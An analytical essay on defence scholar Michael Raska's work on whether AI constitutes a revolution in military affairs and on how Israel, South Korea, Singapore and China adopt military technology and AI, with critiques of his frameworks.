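# Michael Raska's research on military AI and defence innovation

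## Does Raska think AI is a revolution in warfare?

Michael Raska is a defence scholar who studies how armed forces adopt new technology and whether it changes the way they fight. He earned a master's degree at Yonsei University in South Korea and a doctorate at the National University of Singapore, then made his career at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank within Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. In January 2026 RSIS listed him as an assistant professor in its Military Transformations Programme, a research group on disruptive military technology that he had earlier coordinated. By July 2026 RSIS no longer listed him among the programme's staff, though it still listed his publications there, so his present post is uncertain.

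In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Raska and his RSIS colleague Richard Bitzinger considered whether AI is a revolution in military affairs and declined to say yes. They wrote that success would depend less on the technology than on steady funding, expertise and institutions agile enough to use it. Raska's main book, *Military Innovation in Small States* (2016), compares Israel, South Korea and Singapore. He later co-edited two collections on newer technology, *Defence Innovation and the 4th Industrial Revolution* (2022) and *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023). He has also taught at Singapore's military staff college, and has done research and teaching for the Ministry of Defence, every branch of the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) and the government's Defence Science and Technology Agency, which hosts the 2019 essay. Few academics get that close to the officers and engineers who would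 have to make military AI work. This gives him a stake, since these institutions are his audience and part of his subject, but it has not made him a promoter of the technology.

### What would count as a revolution

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a combination of changes in technology, organisation and doctrine (an armed force's official ideas about how to fight) that transforms how wars are fought. In *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare*, the strategist Colin Gray (2006) defined an RMA more simply as "a radical change in the character or conduct of war", because he argued that every further detail invites objections. Gray's definition is broader because it would include a weapon that transformed combat even if armies kept their old organisation.

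Defence innovation is the development of new military technology and capability by governments, laboratories and industry, while military innovation is change in how armed forces organise, plan and fight. If a ministry pays a laboratory for target-recognition software but the army still fights in the same formations by the same manual, there has been defence innovation but no military innovation. Raska's 2016 book quotes the political scientist Stephen Rosen's demanding definition of a major innovation as one that forces one of a service's main combat arms to change its concepts of operation and to abandon or downgrade traditional missions.

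Raska does not always distinguish defence innovation from military innovation. *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies* (Raska, 2020) also counts new tactics, strategies and structures as defence innovation. The distinction is still useful because his criticism of earlier revolutions is, in effect, that defence innovation got well ahead of military innovation.

### Five waves of promised revolution

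Raska's *The AI Wave in Military Affairs* (2022), a chapter written for the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, divides the IT-RMA, the revolution that information technology was supposed to bring to warfare, into five stages. The first began in the early 1980s, when Soviet strategists wrote of a "Military-Technical Revolution". They expected precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command to change the conduct of war by combining into "reconnaissance-strike complexes", networks that find a target and hit it. Raska may date the beginning a little late. Watts (2011) writes in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* that Soviet theorists were discussing such a revolution from the mid-1970s.

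American strategists adopted and reworked the idea in the early 1990s. In 1992 the Office of Net Assessment, a small but influential Pentagon office under Andrew Marshall, began to circulate a study by Andrew Krepinevich of whether the Soviet theorists had been right. The Gulf War of 1991 already seemed to have shown that they were. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, recalls that precision weapons disabled Iraqi command and control, satellite navigation let American armour cross a trackless desert, and the ground war ended in about 100 hours.

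Raska calls the enthusiasm that followed in the later 1990s "technophilic". Admiral William Owens proposed a "system of systems" that would identify, track and destroy targets across a theatre of war or even the globe. Laird (2026), in *From Revolution to Reality*, remembers promises in briefing slides to lift the fog of war and deliver swift, decisive victories. According to Raska's 2016 book, proponents expected the new systems to help against the whole widening range of threats, including low-intensity and irregular wars, and to give the states that adopted them a considerable advantage over those that did not. The Brookings Institution, in *Beware the RMAnia*, judged the most ambitious concepts vague and exaggerated, though it did not dismiss the case for rapid change.

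In the early 2000s the Pentagon expanded the idea into a broader programme of "defence transformation", and the theory underwent its first partial empirical tests. SLDinfo's *Lessons in Military Transformation* (2026) describes one ambition of the programme, "effects-based operations", which were meant to achieve strategic goals without the usual attrition. From 2005 opinion turned against the theory as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cast doubt on it. Critics whom Raska cites, including Lawrence Freedman, complained that officials justified virtually every proposal as a new way of thinking and fighting. To them this looked like disorientation, with budget requests taking the place of strategy.

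Calling this last stage a wave of revolution is a little odd, since it consists of people doubting that there was one. This shows that Raska is counting phases in a mostly American argument about war, and only indirectly changes in war itself. The phases also overlap more than a numbered list suggests. Gray published doubts about the RMA in 1996, when enthusiasm for it was at its height, and reported in early 2006 that the American armed forces were still firmly committed to transformation.

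Raska concludes that over the four decades, the ambitions "nearly always surpassed available technological, organizational, and budgetary capabilities". Armed forces improved incrementally and mostly fitted digital technology into their existing conventional platforms. Planners expected technology to solve complicated strategic problems and gave too little thought to how enemies would adapt. Wirtz adds that the promises grew so large partly because the RMA appealed to politicians who were cutting defence budgets after the Cold War, as it seemed to offer more force for less money.

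Raska delivers this verdict on the period as a whole and does not prove it for each wave, and a good deal depends on how success is measured. Wirtz notes that American forces eventually got a working reconnaissance-strike complex, which then came to seem somewhat less promising as a way to win wars by itself. Raska similarly says that network-centric warfare, the linking of sensors, commanders and weapons, has matured. The IT-RMA therefore failed to deliver what its advocates promised, but it is less clear whether it failed as a change in warfare, and the same ambiguity applies to AI.

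### AI as the sixth wave

Raska thinks that AI has started a new wave of revolution in military affairs (RMA), different from the earlier ones, but he stops short of saying that it has already transformed war. Raska (2020), in *The Sixth RMA Wave*, named this wave, which he sees as driven by AI and autonomous systems and under way since the mid-2010s. The article's subtitle is a question, "Disruption in Military Affairs?". In the abstract, he expects "significant military changes across geopolitical lines", but says that some countries and regions will feel them far more than others. Two years later, he wrote that "one could argue" that an AI-RMA has emerged. Doicariu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same numbering and also treats a sixth RMA as a possibility.

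Raska's count of the waves has changed. He published *Five Waves of RMA Theory* (2011) in *Pointer*, the journal of the SAF, and his 2016 book has a chapter on the "six waves" of RMA theory, process and debate. The 2020 article returns to five waves of IT-RMA and makes AI the sixth. Perhaps he added the AI wave in the middle of the decade, when he thinks it began, and developed the idea in the later article. But the chapter title does not identify the sixth wave, and the book's introduction describes the whole debate as a passage from industrial-age to information-age warfare, so he may instead have counted the earlier waves differently. The difference matters little as long as "sixth" is not treated as a measurement.

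The argument for a difference rests on three drivers, which Raska set out most fully in 2022. One is rivalry with a peer. He writes that for the first time in decades, the United States faces a competitor, China, that can carry out its own AI-RMA. In RSIS's *The Contours of Emerging Technologies and Future Warfare* (2022), Bitzinger and Raska predicted that China would reach de facto military parity with the United States by the 2040s.

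This is in tension with what Raska had written shortly before. In January 2020 he found that China's arms industry had limited capacity for cutting-edge research, lagged in engines and defence electronics, and lacked real internal competition. Outside opinion was also divided. In *How AI is changing warfare* (2024), an *Economist* article republished by the American think tank CNAS, CNAS analyst Jacob Stokes said that none of China's lethal military power yet appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. A country can match its rivals in AI research before its army matches theirs in using AI. Raska's argument requires only that China be *able* to follow, but this evidence means that the driver describes China's capacity more than its achievements.

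Another driver is that commercial firms now develop much of the relevant dual-use (civilian and military) technology, and armed forces "spin it on" to their own purposes. In earlier decades, large arms manufacturers led development, with some borrowing from civilian industry. The change allows smaller states such as Singapore, South Korea and Israel to develop their own niche capabilities.

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, strikingly bears this out. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's commercial AI model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System during the campaign. They conclude that AI is now central to American warfighting. But dependence on commercial technology is not entirely new. Gray observed in 1996, as Wirtz reports, that the information-technology RMA drew largely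 on commercial technology and would spread quickly for that reason. Raska's claim therefore has to be one of degree, which is how he presents it.

The remaining driver is the changing human role in the use of force. Raska's examples come mostly from air forces. "Combat clouds" combine data from many sources into a live picture of the battle, pick out targets and assign each to the best-placed aircraft, ship or submarine. Some air forces have tried AI as a "virtual backseater" that runs an aircraft's sensors and navigation and looks for targets while the crew flies. Lethal autonomous weapons would go further, but he argues that algorithms may shape the decisions humans believe they are making well before that point. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a closely related worry, raised by critics at a hearing in Washington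 in September 2026, that AI may pick targets faster than people can check them. Their warning is weaker evidence than a measurement, but it suggests that the software is already in use outside the laboratory.

Two of these drivers, great-power rivalry and commercial supply, explain why AI should spread fast and widely. They don't show that it changes how wars are fought, which is what makes something an RMA. Raska's case for an RMA therefore depends almost entirely on the changing human role, and his 2022 evidence for that consisted largely of experiments and plans.

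### What could count against an AI-RMA?

Raska writes that the main issue has become whether Chinese or Russian AI-RMAs can nullify, or at least weaken, the American one, rather than whether AI will bring a "fundamental discontinuity in warfare".

The question is sensible for a defence planner, but it is a flawed test of whether AI is a revolution because it already assumes an American AI-RMA for rivals to nullify. If American forces adopt AI and start to win more easily, the revolution looks real. If they adopt it and gain nothing, the revolution looks just as real, because Chinese AI may have cancelled the gains. Relative advantage cannot settle the matter, since two armies might both rebuild themselves around AI and fight each other to a standstill, which would change warfare a great deal without either gaining an advantage.

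Raska's own work offers a better test. In his January 2020 article, he borrows from the strategist Thomas Mahnken a sequence in which armed forces speculate about a new way of war, then experiment with it, then implement it. Outsiders can look for the signs of implementation: new formations, revised doctrine, money for the new concepts, new branches and career paths, and exercises that use the new doctrine. These signs would appear on both sides even if the two sides' gains cancelled out. The evidence against an AI-RMA would be an army that uses AI everywhere and works faster but is otherwise recognisably the same, with its old missions and promotion ladder. Raska describes almost exactly this happening with information technology. The strongest evidence in favour would be Rosen's sign, a main combat arm giving up a traditional mission because of AI. Raska's 2022 chapter would have been stronger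 if it had applied such a test.

Raska asks whether rivals can cancel the gains from AI, and Gray (2006) argued that they always do. Revolutionary change sets off a search for antidotes, which may be tactical, operational, strategic or political, and "eventually the antidotes triumph". If Gray is right, Raska's question does not distinguish the AI wave from the others. The only open question is how long an advantage lasts, and the technology's commercial origin shortens it. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries don't need to break into Pentagon systems, because they can harvest the logic of the publicly released AI models on which those systems are built. But on Raska's account of innovation, copying a model is easier than copying the organisation that knows how to fight with it, so Elbaum's argument probably shows that a lead in software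 will be short without showing the same for a lead in military practice.

AI could also leave an army weaker from the start, before any rival responds. George Mason University's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025) describes Kendrick Kuo's research on how innovations meant to strengthen armed forces can weaken them.

The war in Ukraine offers the most evidence so far, and it does not clearly favour Raska's scheme. Wirtz applied Gray's 1996 doubts to drones. Wirtz cites striking figures from Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google: a simple drone can cost $500, ten can immobilise a $10 million tank, and drones account for two-thirds of the Russian tanks destroyed in the war. Yet Gray's doubts hold up well. Old methods persist, since drones are more effective alongside artillery, according to reports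 from the front. Opponents adapt to methods that have worked, and Wirtz expects some later technology to push drones into the background.

Wirtz also sees drones as the next phase of the information-based RMA that Soviet theorists identified in the 1970s, which would make Raska's sixth wave a continuation of the first. We cannot tell from the evidence in Ukraine which view is right, partly because many of the drones there are remote-controlled and rely little on AI. Cheap explosive drones flown by human pilots may well be changing the character of war, but that change would not depend on an AI-RMA.

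Gray thought that only the "audit of war" reveals a revolutionary change in warfare, and not always reliably. The foreword to the 2006 monograph adds that even battle may prove little if the terms of combat heavily favour the United States. The same objection can be made to Epic Fury. It shows that a commercial AI model can be used in a real American campaign, but a campaign against Iran is a poor guide to what would happen against an opponent with comparable AI, which is the case Raska's argument addresses.

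## How do small states innovate militarily?

The ideas behind the RMA came mostly from Moscow and Washington. In *Military Innovation in Small States*, Raska studies their diffusion, the spread of military ideas, organisations and technologies from one country to others, to countries with far smaller armed forces. He asks why Israel, South Korea and Singapore changed in such different ways, although all three studied the RMA and bought or built much of its technology. He also asks how small states influenced the theory of the RMA itself. He concludes that all three countries changed mainly by evolution.

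Scholars had already offered several explanations for why armed forces, which tend to prefer tried routines, change. Barry Posen argued that civilian leaders who feel threatened force change on the military, often with help from a few maverick officers. Stephen Rosen credited senior officers who open paths to promotion for reform-minded juniors, a process that can take a decade. Owen Cote emphasised competition between the services, and Dima Adamsky emphasised culture, which leads different armies to draw different doctrines from the same technology. Raska objects that this literature is mostly about great powers making radical changes. Small states rarely invent a new way of war, so a theory that covers only radical change would miss most of what they do.

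### How Raska grades innovation

Raska's framework therefore includes lesser kinds of change. He restated it, with a diagram from the book, in a chapter on South Korea for *Breakthrough on the Peninsula* by Cronin, Bechtol and colleagues (2016). The framework has three dimensions, each with three grades.

| Dimension | Least change | Intermediate | Most change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual path | Emulation: importing another force's way of war | Adaptation: adjusting existing doctrines and methods | Innovation: developing new tactics, strategies and structures |
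| Technological pattern | Speculation | Experimentation | Implementation |
| Organisational change | Exploration: first attempts to build expertise in a new area | Modernisation: continuous upgrades to existing capabilities | Transformation: a break that makes existing capabilities obsolete |

Raska uses Mahnken's sequence for the technological grades and lists signs for recognising them. An army is speculating when it studies recent foreign wars and publishes papers on possible new combat methods. It is experimenting once it spends money on those methods and tries them in field exercises.

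Raska derives the third dimension from the other two, so emulation combined with speculation, for example, counts as exploration. I think this is a weakness, because organisational change separates military innovation from defence innovation and should have its own measure. The dimensions also overlap, because conceptual innovation already includes new structures. In his case studies, Raska does examine commands, manpower and the balance between the services directly, which makes them better than the diagram.

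Raska uses three sets of variables to explain why countries receive different grades. The first is how well a state adapts its strategy, organisation and operations when its security environment changes. The second is its ability to spot, exploit and sustain niche innovations. The third is strategic culture, the shared ideas about the use of force that a country draws from its history.

### Israel and reverse asymmetry

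Israel has to prepare for guerrilla war and terrorism, conventional war, and missile attack at the same time. It has close American support but no mutual defence treaty with the United States. South Korea has both a treaty and American troops on its soil, which the Israeli think tank JISS regards as a powerful deterrent. *Israel's innovation as a main pillar of defence planning* (2024), a chapter that applies Raska's model to the country, identifies scarcity and a "no choice" mentality, which encourage improvisation, as the primary causes of Israeli innovation. It lists Israel's strong arms industry, conscription and the reserves as secondary causes.

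The Yom Kippur War of 1973 exposed serious deficiencies in the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), and Israel developed much of its later military technology to fix them. In RSIS's *Creating Reverse Asymmetry* (2012), Raska writes that Israel was the first country to use "smart weapons" technologies in combat, in Lebanon in 1982. He lists remotely piloted vehicles, integrated electronic warfare, real-time command systems and precision munitions. The claim is plausible only for the combination of these technologies, since American aircraft had dropped laser-guided bombs on Vietnam a decade earlier. Raska adds that the IDF saw them as adaptations to a fixed way of fighting, and that they did not fundamentally alter its concepts or force structure. Yet they influenced American, European and Soviet debates about future war. This is his best evidence that ideas also spread from small states to large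 ones, although Soviet theorists were already discussing a military-technical revolution before 1982.

Reverse asymmetry is a state's effort to cancel the unconventional advantages its opponents have found against it. In the 2012 commentary, Raska describes it more broadly, as using superior technology and people to offset inferior numbers. Israel had been doing that for decades, so the word "reverse" is informative only when it refers to what a state does after its opponents have responded.

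Israel is outnumbered, so it compensates with better weapons and better-trained people. Its opponents respond by avoiding the kind of battle in which that quality counts most and turning to guerrilla methods and rockets. A rocket crew, for instance, can survive against a much stronger army by being hard to find and leaving quickly. Israel therefore needs a way to use its superior firepower against small targets that soon disappear.

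The IDF responded with its "firepower and combined arms" concept. When a sensor finds a target, a ground commander can take immediate "organic control" of any available weapon, including aircraft, ship-launched missiles and artillery, and use it for a precision strike as if it belonged to the ground unit. This gives the rocket crew less time to escape and lets a small force get more out of its weapons. Raska and Stonaker write in *Continuity and Change in Israel's Security Conceptions* (2011) that the concept makes no distinction between states and non-state groups, so Israel can use the same system against both.

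The same summary describes an earlier attempt, begun in the late 1990s, to reorganise the IDF's operations around new RMA concepts. These included a planning method called Systemic Operational Design, which shaped the IDF's 2006 doctrine. Officers argued over whether such complicated language and procedures were usable. The Second Lebanon War in 2006 forced the IDF to rethink the doctrine. This bold conceptual innovation did worse than the piecemeal adaptations of 1982.

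Raska explains how the firepower concept should work but gives no evidence of its results. He does report IDF traditionalists' objection that Israel cannot end its conflicts by military means alone, however good its technology. *Israel's Asymmetric Wars*, a critical study of the country's campaigns against irregular groups, calls the campaigns' results "mediocre" and argues that they killed innocent civilians, caused escalation and made Israel look like the aggressor. If that is right, reverse asymmetry can stop an opponent from hiding but still leave it with the political advantages of being the weaker side.

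### South Korea buys the hardware

South Korea faces threats at least as serious as Israel's, ranging from North Korean nuclear weapons to the possible collapse of the North Korean state. China's growing power is a further worry. The main difference is South Korea's alliance with the United States, which practically dominated South Korean defence planning during the Cold War and later used the peninsula as a testing ground. During a joint exercise in 1998, for example, the US Navy tried out a new network linking land and sea forces. Weitz (2013), in *South Korea's Evolving Defense Industry*, notes that the need to operate with American forces often decided what Seoul bought.

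South Korea's own arms industry was not an obstacle to military innovation. In *Defense Innovation and Industrialization in South Korea*, Moon and Paek describe the industry's move from imitation and assembly to "creative imitation" and say it made remarkable progress in RMA-related fields such as command and surveillance.

In the 1990s, South Korean planners took their ideas about future war largely from the American debate about a "revolution in military affairs". In a vision published in 1998, the air force assumed that Korea would be unified by 2025 and that air and naval power would replace the army's dominance. The defence ministry's *Defense Reform Plan 2020*, published in 2005 and also influenced by French reforms, was more concrete. It would have cut the armed forces from 690,000 people to 500,000, merged two field armies under one command, and replaced a third to a half of the main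 weapon systems, which were largely outdated. Total defence spending from 2006 to 2020 was to be about 621 trillion won. The ministry assumed that the North Korean threat would shrink by 2020.

The costs and timetable soon proved unrealistic, and in 2009 the government scaled back some purchases and adjusted the troop cuts. The following year, a North Korean submarine sank the corvette *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors, and North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong Island. After the sinking, President Lee Myung-bak ordered a review of the whole defence posture, and the plan that followed in 2011 concentrated on prompt retaliation for such attacks. This only partly fits Posen's theory. Civilians stepped in under high threat, as he would expect, but they focused on the immediate danger rather than on a new way of war.

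Raska calls the result "modernisation plus", a term he takes from Peter Dombrowski and Andrew Ross. South Korea acquired better weapons and made some changes to doctrine, organisation and training, but did not achieve disruptive innovation. He places the country in the speculation phase during the 1990s and in the experimentation phase after that. *Military Technological Innovation of the ROK* (2022), a Korean journal article about a later round of reforms, similarly finds almost no visible gain in combat power despite the time and effort spent.

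Raska gives several reasons why South Korea's armed forces kept their old structure, including the army's dominance over the other services, short-term planning, reliance on American forces and a lack of combat experience since Vietnam. He also blames a strategic culture shaped partly by Confucian respect for seniority, in which officers wait for orders and are not rewarded for improvising. The cultural argument is the least convincing. Raska himself finds it puzzling that the armed forces kept this structure while the information revolution transformed South Korea's society and economy. National culture cannot easily explain the difference, because South Korean firms share it, and the army's control over money and posts is a better explanation.

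### Singapore's phased transformation

Singapore has no equivalent of North Korea on its border. Its defence ministry says the Singapore Armed Forces began their third-generation, or "3G", transformation in 2004 because of terrorism, piracy, limited resources and new technology. The first generation had provided basic defence from the 1960s, and the second had modernised the three services from the early 1980s. The "3G+" in Raska's book refers to the third generation and its continuation.

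Singapore has no treaty that commits the United States to defend it, and relies on its own deterrent and a range of partnerships. Its defence industry reflects this approach. *Considerations for the Evolution of Singapore's Defence Industrial Strategy* (Novella and Harjani, 2026) describes a strategy of selective specialisation, strong foreign partnerships and a focus on domestic operational needs.

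Many advanced armed forces had pursued the central idea of 3G, linking sensors and weapons through a network, since the early 1990s. Singapore's contribution was how it put the idea into practice. In RSIS's *The SAF After Next Incarnation* (2019), Raska describes a "structured-phased approach". The SAF first buys equipment and forms units to use it. It then sets up new operational commands for a wider range of missions, and finally revises training and education so that its people can make the system work.

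Raska concludes that Singapore has become an adaptive "systems-integrator" rather than a "disruptive innovator". It is very good at making complicated systems work together, partly because it uses technology to make up for its small population. He thinks this has also encouraged a belief that technological superiority decides military effectiveness.

Singapore seems to have gone further than South Korea in changing how its forces are organised. Janes (2021) reported that the army's 3G transformation had culminated in a networked division. One of its brigades can control rocket artillery, Apache helicopters and the air force's F-15SG and F-16 aircraft. That is close to Israel's organic control, and it required new formations as well as new equipment. But it has not been tested in war. In *Building Blocks of 3rd Generation SAF* (2009), published in the SAF's own magazine, Cyberpioneer, the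 defence minister, Teo Chee Hean, declared that the key building blocks were already in place. His statement is little evidence of how the force would perform in combat.

### Three rather similar countries

In an earlier paper for an RSIS seminar, Raska compared only Israel and South Korea, and attributed their different paths to differences in strategic and operational adaptability. The book adds Singapore as a third case, along with the concepts of niche innovation and strategic culture. Its cases show that a serious threat is not enough to produce innovation, since South Korea faces one but changed slowly. They also suggest that organisational change doesn't require combat experience, since Singapore has built new formations without it.

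Israel, Singapore and South Korea are useful to compare because they are similar. All three are wealthy and technologically advanced and have conscription, so none of these factors can easily explain why they differ. Harari, Tal-Shir and Reiner (2019), in *Military and Business Strategic Transformation from the Perspective of National Culture*, chose Singapore and South Korea, along with Britain, because they resemble Israel.

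Raska's cases cannot show whether a small state needs wealth, conscription or advanced industry to innovate, because they do not include a poor state or one that tried to adopt the RMA and failed entirely. They do include some failures, such as Israel's 2006 doctrine and much of South Korea's 2005 plan, but all three countries had the resources to try again. A planner in a poor country can learn from the book how rich small states differ, but not whether the same methods would work at home.

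South Korea is also hardly small. By Raska's figures it had the world's eleventh-largest economy in 2016, and Weitz ranks it twelfth in military spending for 2011. It has since grown in importance, and was the fourth-largest arms exporter in 2025 according to ISDP (2026). It looks small only beside China, Russia, Japan and the United States, though that is a reasonable definition of smallness for a study of strategy. Like Singapore, South Korea also worries about finding enough people to serve. According to the 2005 plan, the falling birth rate would leave too few conscripts by 2020 to sustain a force of 690,000.

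Adaptability is hard to separate from the innovation it is supposed to explain. Raska cites South Korea's static, army-dominated posture as evidence that it lacked adaptability, but that posture is also what the reforms failed to change. To avoid circular reasoning, he would need to measure how adaptable the armed forces were before the reforms began, for example by how quickly they had responded to earlier shocks. With only three countries and three broad sets of variables, it is also hard to tell which variable mattered most.

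This weakens his policy advice, which relies on the same variables. In his chapter for Cronin and colleagues, he urges South Korea to plan more adaptably, to identify and respond to military innovation better, and in the long term to change its strategic culture. He also wants better defence management, including more skilled personnel and stronger research institutions, so that the country can pay for new technology while keeping its existing forces ready. The advice on management is the most useful because a ministry can act on it directly. Advice to change an army's culture is less useful unless it explains how, and the Korean case suggests starting with who controls budgets and promotions.

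Searches found no published reviews of the book. The 2024 chapter on Israel shows that other researchers have found the framework useful for comparing countries, but describing cases is a much easier test of a framework than predicting which armed forces will change.

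## How are Asian militaries adopting AI, and what holds them back?

China, South Korea and Singapore are adopting AI in their armed forces, but none has clearly changed how it fights as a result. Raska thinks the main obstacle is organisational. In *AI in Defence Strategies of Small States*, he writes that AI depends on "how military organisations manage the technology" as well as on the technology.

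For several years, Raska has compared how militaries adopt AI. In *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*, he and Bitzinger ask how modern armies are fitting AI into their plans and which variables influence adoption. A related project, *Artificial Intelligence in Asian Armies*, won a grant in 2021 to compare East Asian militaries, partly to help Singapore's defence policymakers notice new approaches to combat. A later article, *Emerging Technologies, Defence Innovation & Military Change* (2024), has a subtitle about how the AI wave will change warfare in East Asia. The widest comparison is *The Very Long Game* (2024), edited by Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky, which examines 25 countries under the same headings and includes Raska's chapter on Singapore.

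### China

In his chapter on China in *The Very Long Game*, John Lee writes that the country has a clear focus on military AI and plenty of resources for it. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) already uses AI for logistics, training simulations, wargaming and weapons development. Yet Lee finds that most Chinese analysts, and many foreign ones, seem to think the PLA is far from revolutionary use of AI. The PLA is still struggling with institutional reform and with joint operations, in which the services fight under a single plan.

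Experts at an RSIS workshop in February 2026 gave a similar account, according to *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026). Dennis Wilder of Georgetown University said that the PLA's branches and agencies share little intelligence with each other and often send it straight to Xi Jinping, which creates bottlenecks. AI could make this worse if it helps each agency send more reports to the same overworked leader. James Char of RSIS also pointed to the purges. The removal of two senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, in January 2026 reportedly left China's top military body short of members.

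These are outsiders' judgements of a secretive military, and none measures how well its AI works. They do suggest that China does not lack enthusiasm for military AI. The PLA has trained with drone swarms and is studying the war in Ukraine closely. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that "intelligentization", the use of AI-based weapons systems, has become the focus of China's military reforms. At the workshop, Char saw some technological determinism in the PLA and recommended closer study of whether its personnel have the training to use AI.

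### South Korea and its neighbours

The state leads military AI adoption in South Korea. In *The Very Long Game*, Youngwook Park writes that the defence ministry is setting up a national defence AI centre, designating pilot units and trying to attract civilians from the technology sector. The ministry plans to move gradually from AI that recognises things to AI that supports decisions.

Brian Waidelich of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, told the RSIS workshop that South Korea appears to have outpaced Japan in adopting military AI. The two countries have similar security problems, ageing populations and doubts about their alliances with the United States. Waidelich attributed the difference to South Korea's more centralised decision-making, its use of demonstration units to test AI before using it more widely, and its firmer targets for personnel and capabilities.

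This is surprising given how slowly South Korea's armed forces changed with information technology. Leaders with strong central authority can order trials and set targets quickly, but they can't as easily make officers improvise or persuade the army to give up posts. On Raska's scale, demonstration units are still experimentation, the phase South Korea had already reached with information technology, and changing the rest of the force is harder.

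Organisation also explains only part of Japan's delay. Japan and Taiwan both face obstacles that a new AI office would not remove. Motohiro Tsuchiya's chapter in the same book describes a reluctance in Japan, especially in universities, to do military research, which dates from the end of the Second World War. Serious discussion of defence AI began there only around 2022. In Taiwan, according to Kitsch Liao's chapter, a legacy of authoritarian rule has left the defence establishment disconnected from both the civilian government and an excellent civilian technology sector.

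### Singapore

Singapore's small population limits how many soldiers it can recruit, so AI is attractive if it lets one person do the work of several or learn a job faster. The Singapore Armed Forces has used a commercial drone, the Skydio X10, that largely flies itself, so its operator can concentrate on searching for targets. This ease of use matters because conscripts serve for about two years. But AI also requires engineers and data specialists, who are scarce too, and the need for them offsets some of the saving in soldiers.

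In his 2024 chapter, Raska gives a broader motive than manpower, arguing that Singapore wants to meet the SAF's future needs and, perhaps more importantly, to sustain the new technology across its civilian and military institutions. He calls the method the "Ops-Tech" model, in which people who understand operations work closely with people who understand technology. In February 2025, the defence minister said that Singapore had assumed AI would enter military operations and had asked only how quickly it would do so and how large a role it would play (Ng, 2025, *Remarks By Minister For Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*).

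Two institutions are central to the Singapore Armed Forces' (SAF) adoption of AI. The Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) employs the engineers who develop and buy much of the SAF's technology. The Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS), the SAF's newest service, handles cyber operations, signals intelligence and data, and has its own centre for bringing operators and technologists together. Creating a service is a much bigger organisational change than buying software. It can give digital specialists their own commanders and careers, but it could also create another silo. Raska wants the DIS to avoid this by becoming a hub that combines drone video, cyber operations and AI analysis for the other services.

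The engineers and operators together built the SAF's command system for matching weapons to targets. The system first has to find the target. Shephard Media's *Singapore employs more AI in air force command post* reports that during Exercise Forging Sabre in Idaho, DSTA software automatically located and marked static and moving targets in video from Heron 1 drones. For a moving target, a "target look-ahead" function then used its speed, the terrain and its potential routes to predict where it would go next. This prediction helps in choosing a weapon, because an aircraft ten minutes away is little use against a lorry that will reach a town in five, while a nearby rocket battery might hit it in time. The exercise showed that the software could work in a command post, but it is weaker evidence of how the software would cope with an enemy who uses decoys or jams the drones' video.

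Singapore is also adding generative AI. In March 2025 its defence ministry, DSTA and the defence research organisation DSO National Laboratories agreed to adapt language models from the French company Mistral AI to help the SAF interpret information and make decisions, as *Singapore's Defence Ministry Partners with France's Mistral AI to Develop Generative AI* (2025) reports. Singapore's own engineers help shape the models but still depend on a foreign company for the underlying technology.

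### Why Raska blames organisations

In his 2022 chapter, Raska argues that armed forces must link their services' battle-management systems, sensors and weapons in real time, and that the links have to be organisational and operational as well as technical. Suppose a navy radar detects a hostile boat and an army rocket battery is best placed to hit it. If the two services use different data formats, or the army does not trust the navy's identification, an officer has to check the details and enter them again. The boat may escape during that delay, even if an AI system chose the right weapon within a second. Better software can translate the formats, but it can't settle which service has the authority to fire.

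Other countries have the same trouble. In *The Very Long Game*, Lauren Kahn found that American organisations working on AI were often cut off from each other and from the data they needed, and that the Pentagon had not yet turned commercial AI into military capability on a broad scale. The use of Claude in Operation Epic Fury suggests that the Pentagon has made progress since then. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Book Review* concludes from the book's 25 cases that institutional obstacles appear regardless of political system or economic model. This is good evidence for Raska's view that organisations are the bottleneck, but obstacles that appear everywhere cannot by themselves explain why one country is ahead of another. For that we need details like Waidelich's.

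Slow procurement is another obstacle. Raska wrote in *Caught Between*, an October 2026 article for the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, that drones and AI can evolve within months while doctrine, procurement and force structures take years to change. A drone that meets its specification may therefore be out of date when it arrives.

A year earlier, Raska (2025), in *In a world rushing for arms, Singapore must 'outsmart the queue'*, described a "queue economy of arms", in which a small state's defence depends partly on its place in the production line. He cited reports that American officials were debating whether to keep scarce Patriot missiles for their own troops or sell them to Denmark. Raska concluded that Singapore needs a more agile defence ecosystem that tolerates more risk. But this bottleneck lies partly outside the buyer's organisation, because even a perfectly run ministry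 would have to wait if the seller kept the missiles. Agility helps mainly by letting a country find another supplier or build a substitute.

Raska's most fundamental criticism is of what armed forces want AI for. The first of the ETH article's five priorities is to rethink outdated conceptions of warfare. He warns against trying to "bolt AI" onto existing models, and says that Western militaries remain attached to large platforms and hierarchical command and often mistake technological modernisation for military innovation. AI may then only speed up what they already do. He also worries that technology companies, while offering speed, bring commercial priorities and new dependencies, and he wants defence organisations to keep the authority to decide what they need and which risks are acceptable.

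Two tools that Singapore's air force tested in Australia in October 2026 are a good example of doing the same things faster without changing the missions themselves. Wong (2026) reports in *RSAF trials AI-enabled tools that speed up mission planning* that one tool cut the time needed to plan a helicopter flight from two hours to 20 minutes, and the other shortened the coordination of air strikes by up to 80%. Although the headline describes the tools as AI-enabled, the developers are still planning to add machine learning to the helicopter tool.

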